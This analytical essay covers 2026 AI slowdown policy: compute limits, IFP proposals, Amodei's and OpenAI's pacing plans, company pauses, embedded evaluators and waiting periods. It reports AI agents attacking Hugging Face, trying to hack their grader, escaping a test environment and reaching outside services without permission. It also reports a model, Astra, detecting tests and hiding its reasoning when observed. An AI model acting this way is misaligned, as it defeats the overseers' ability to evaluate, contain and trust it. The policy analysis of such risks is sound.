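Once a developer had trained a dangerous model, even one it never released, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other countries, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

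The training limit could also stop working without anyone breaking it. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose the first dangerous model needs 10,000 chips, and the rules let people keep 16 chips unmonitored, as in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. Someone could train that model on 16 chips in the same time once the computing power needed had fallen 625-fold. This would take almost six years at threefold a year, or about 19 months at sixtyfold. The proposed agreement would restrict research for this reason.

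Barnett doesn't think anyone will be able to see the point of no return as it approaches. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it. He recommends acting early by tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He would also steer small buyers towards renting computing power, so that the chips stay in large data centres.

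Barnett sets a strict standard, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. Some people would say today's models, which already do much of the coding at AI companies, are close to that. The reversibility ratings are also his own judgements, and MIRI favours a halt that could last for decades. A government that wanted only a year's delay from its own companies could still get one after many of these developments, and Barnett acknowledges that his measures matter less to governments willing to accept lower assurance.

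### What people who doubt the danger could support

The argument for acting before it's too late could apply to any danger at any time, so it needs a limit on how much to sacrifice for precautions. IFP tries to set one. It doesn't claim that automated AI research already justifies a slowdown, and it notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. It recommends steps that would take few resources or be useful even if the danger never appears.

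IFP's other criteria are that a measure should target only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and not create powers that someone is likely to misuse. It makes 23 recommendations on this basis. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year, which is less than a thousandth of the cost of a $100 billion data centre. It would also let CAISI staff work inside AI companies.

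Several bills in Congress would help officials learn about danger sooner. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Another bill would protect employees who report dangers. IFP says neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems.

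CAISI would also draft in advance the thresholds that trigger IFP's conditional slowdown. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach a threshold can still agree on what should happen if it does. IFP also recommends better computer security and earlier detection of new diseases, which would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

Some of IFP's recommendations are in tension. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to lengthen the United States' lead and give it more time and leverage. It also wants the American and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to prepare joint guidelines and verification. As with Amodei's similar proposal, the controls could make Beijing less willing to join a pause.

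Opponents of a slowdown may also suspect that preparation is the first step towards one, and for some supporters of preparation it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which may eventually lead to a worldwide halt. But Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to build up their capacity before the risks are unmistakable, even though they assume that advanced AI will probably do more good than harm. Sceptics could accept the parts that only produce information, such as incident reports and a register of large data centres, and still vote against a law that lets an official stop a training run. If they turned out to be wrong, the government would know about the danger sooner but would still need a new law to stop it.

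## What happened after AI leaders said development should slow

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. No major lab paused. In May Google announced that it was training its Gemini models, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

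By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. Their later actions come closest to testing what changes when decision-makers recognise the danger. The test is imperfect because, over the same years, AI became far more capable and the companies had far more money at stake.

### Why a pause seemed pointless in 2023

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the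 risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

This is close to Bostrom's view that a month of delay is worth more late than early. But time is useful for more than alignment research. A government that had started in 2023 could have had a law and trained inspectors by 2026, and neither requires a capable model to study. The argument also lacks a criterion for when models are good enough to be worth pausing for, so a developer could always reply that the next one will teach researchers more.

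### The summer of 2026

Amodei changed his mind about pace for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he says made progress drastically faster from about the summer. Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

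According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models did unplanned or forbidden things during tests. Some models went online and intruded on websites, so far without serious consequences.

These incidents seem to have worked as warning shots, at least for Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already asked the government in June to require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. The incidents moved him from wanting tests to wanting a slower pace, a smaller change than someone who saw no danger would have had to make.

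The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in the same month as the attack and asked for tools to slow automated AI research. By 29 July it had 1,171 signatories, including Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines.

The signatories' comments show they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said the world must coordinate to slow it. Schulman wrote more cautiously that the statement would help create common knowledge about a "possible need" for coordination. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Edward Hughes, of the company Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI would change society. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an American-backed effort was vital to the free world's liberties.

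They could all sign the statement because signing meant supporting a way to slow AI development, without agreeing on when to use it. Someone who wants to slow down today and someone who wants to slow down only in an emergency can both support that. They would probably disagree once a government had to decide how fast development should go.

### Three steps, only one of which a company can take alone

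On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
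3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step could let outsiders check whether developers keep a promise to slow down, and the other two steps depend on such checks, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

Amodei favours checkpoints rather than a halt to training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes how they would work. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further or deploying it. Companies would use the extra time to work on alignment, improve tests, fix weaknesses in how they monitor and contain models, and study what happens inside them (interpretability).

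The first replies were friendly. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed about pacing frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken a similar position earlier. In her comment on the July statement, Google scientist Stephanie Chan named him among several leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

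Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI or if a single person or company gained too much power, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The second worry is a reason not to end competition by merging the companies.

### What the companies did

The table sets out several occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic held back.

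| Step | Trigger | Scope | Length, and whether work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February | Its hacking ability | Release to customers | About four months, then released |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August | An unreleased model escaped from its test environment | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
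| OpenAI pauses again, September | An agent in training reached an outside service without permission | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No fixed length; OpenAI said it would resume once it had more safeguards |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | At least six weeks, to January, and longer if the safety work isn't ready |
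| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models, November | It wants to get better at spotting misuse | Release to the public | Until its safeguards improve |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the August pause, during which OpenAI also moved resources into safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date, and the Press Trust of India reported what set off the September pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) covers the hold on releases.

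OpenAI's two pauses each followed an incident at the company. This fits the idea that a visible failure can slow a company down, though these incidents slowed only OpenAI, not its rivals. Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, but by November it was willing to accept some delay even if its rivals didn't slow down.

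The August pause gave safety testers time to study OpenAI's new model, Astra. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, they found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers warned OpenAI that they had no reliable way to judge Astra's safety, but the company released it without waiting longer.

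Competition keeps such pauses short, according to the same account. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A careless rival can therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards even when OpenAI's view of the danger hasn't changed.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In Carlsmith's terms, moving an engineer from capabilities to safety both slows the frontier and extends the safety range. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that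 the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. That number is weak evidence of how much safer Anthropic is, because it doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The aim is for outsiders to understand Anthropic's systems about as well as Anthropic does, without the company having to publish information that criminals or competitors could use.

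Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that practices like this will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic leads, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

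In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes they are. Rivals then copy Anthropic's speed along with its care. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, other companies will overestimate how much the practice helps with hiring, though he admits the effects are usually good.

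Seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, six companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a measure similar to his first step. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor who visits once a year might satisfy that pledge, but Amodei asked for evaluators who are present all the time.

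The rest of Amodei's plan has had less success in Washington. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the dialogue with China has produced no agreement on how fast to develop AI. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering what he called an early outline of a possible federal law.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for that law. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. A waiting period would slow automated AI research, and regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

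The most specific limit on speed is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could use only older models to help improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. If a company finished a new generation every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean each generation could get help only from models at least two generations older. The wait would also give people time to study a model before the company uses it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

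In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much delay such measures would bring. He gives median results from a forecasting model and stresses that the uncertainty is large. The last column below combines his delays with Gan's figure for the value of a month at full speed. The results are only a rough guide, because the two models weren't built to fit together and Gan's figure assumes that all the labs delay.

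| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Chance of catastrophe, if it starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities in general | Same estimate | 74.8% |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 73% |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 62–67% |

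The last row is somewhat too optimistic because each month of delay removes less risk than the one before. Lifland's estimate for that row is also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly more capable models.

Lifland says the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, so the next model starts from better methods. He thinks the true postponement is a little longer than his model estimates. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could greatly weaken Anthropic's competitive position and still barely change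 when dangerous AI arrives.

The AI Futures Project supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and it disagrees with Amodei about pausing. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

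The underlying disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei writes that the right choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as thinking that a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland thinks researchers need many more years than the American lead allows. Amodei's plan could work if alignment needs one more year, but if it needs ten, a 90-day waiting period mostly helps by making time for the negotiations.

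### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond human control", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

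OpenAI's preferred yardstick for the thresholds is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and improves smoothly as models get larger, so a regulator could anticipate when models would reach a threshold. But companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way. They also train models further after pretraining, for example to act as agents, which can make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it wants the first threshold to depend mainly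 on whether people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI says in the same proposal that it wants a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed. Amodei also wants to keep competition and use it to spread good practices. Both want a coordinated slowdown under new rules, partly so that a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless one. Neither is proposing to end the race by removing rivals.

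### Did the frontier slow down?

The companies' releases show little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. One of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

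However, releases are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. A model that came out in November was mostly finished before anyone paused, and the run Anthropic postponed to January can't affect a ranking of released models until well into 2027. Even then, a delay of a few days would be far too small to detect.

It is uncertain whether the frontier has sped up. Amodei says it has advanced drastically faster since the summer, while IFP noted that Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August. Both could be right, because Amodei can see unreleased models and Epoch mostly can't, but the public has to take his main reason for slowing down partly on trust. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity over time, which could help if other companies did the same.

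Only some of these steps could have slowed AI development. Pausing training does slow it, as does making new models wait before they help with research, but so far only at the company that takes the step. Holding back a finished model doesn't slow development if the company keeps using it for research. Evaluators, the accord and the July statement don't slow development or reduce competition by themselves, but an evaluator who can confirm that a company is obeying a limit would make a common rule easier to enforce.

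Almost nothing reduced competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell to the same customers, and a company that pauses makes it easier for the others to win them. The main exception is Amodei's proposals on China. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills intended to slow or restrain Chinese AI development, along with the chip export controls he already favoured. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the American lead, giving American companies more time to slow down, though Beijing already sees such proposals as an attempt to hold it back.

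Recognition of danger therefore seems to have changed what company leaders ask for much more than it has changed the pace of development. The models of racing predict roughly this result when rivals share a fear but no rule binds them all. The result would look the same whether all the leaders were sincere or some were not.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest stock market listing in history, which raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announcement was good publicity and cost the company little. The products that bring in revenue came out on schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in its listing prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed the training run by more than a month. It described the delay there as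 a business risk, which Amodei then presented in his essay as an example of responsible leadership.

The essay's effect on the share price is unclear. The shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but many index funds had to buy them that day, and Tech Trenches says it can't separate the two causes.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one. It still believes the date changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff, who now work inside the company, could presumably check. They would have more trouble checking compliance with the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which the rule exempts.

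Another complaint is that regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, says that only firms with many lawyers could cope with Amodei's rules, so those firms would end up writing them. He also says that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off. The worry about competition has some basis, because audits and evaluators have fixed costs. If these were $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 5 percent from one that earns $1 billion.

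But the waiting period could have the opposite effect. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mainly hold back whoever is ahead. A challenger whose new model only matched existing ones might not have to wait, so it could catch up. The rule would not cover a video company that trains no frontier models.

The details of Amodei's proposal are the best evidence against the charge. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would ask for one weak federal standard and protection from lawsuits. Holding back Mythos was also probably expensive, because by Amodei's account Anthropic gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

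Ojha defends Amodei more personally in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, which discusses an earlier essay. Ojha sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming and who takes opposing arguments seriously. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a sincere person can still prefer the rules that suit his company.

Amodei's motives affect how far to trust what he says about unreleased models. They matter less in judging whether a waiting period would reduce the risk, because it would delay AI by the same number of months whatever his reason for proposing it. The export controls deserve more suspicion because they would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic.
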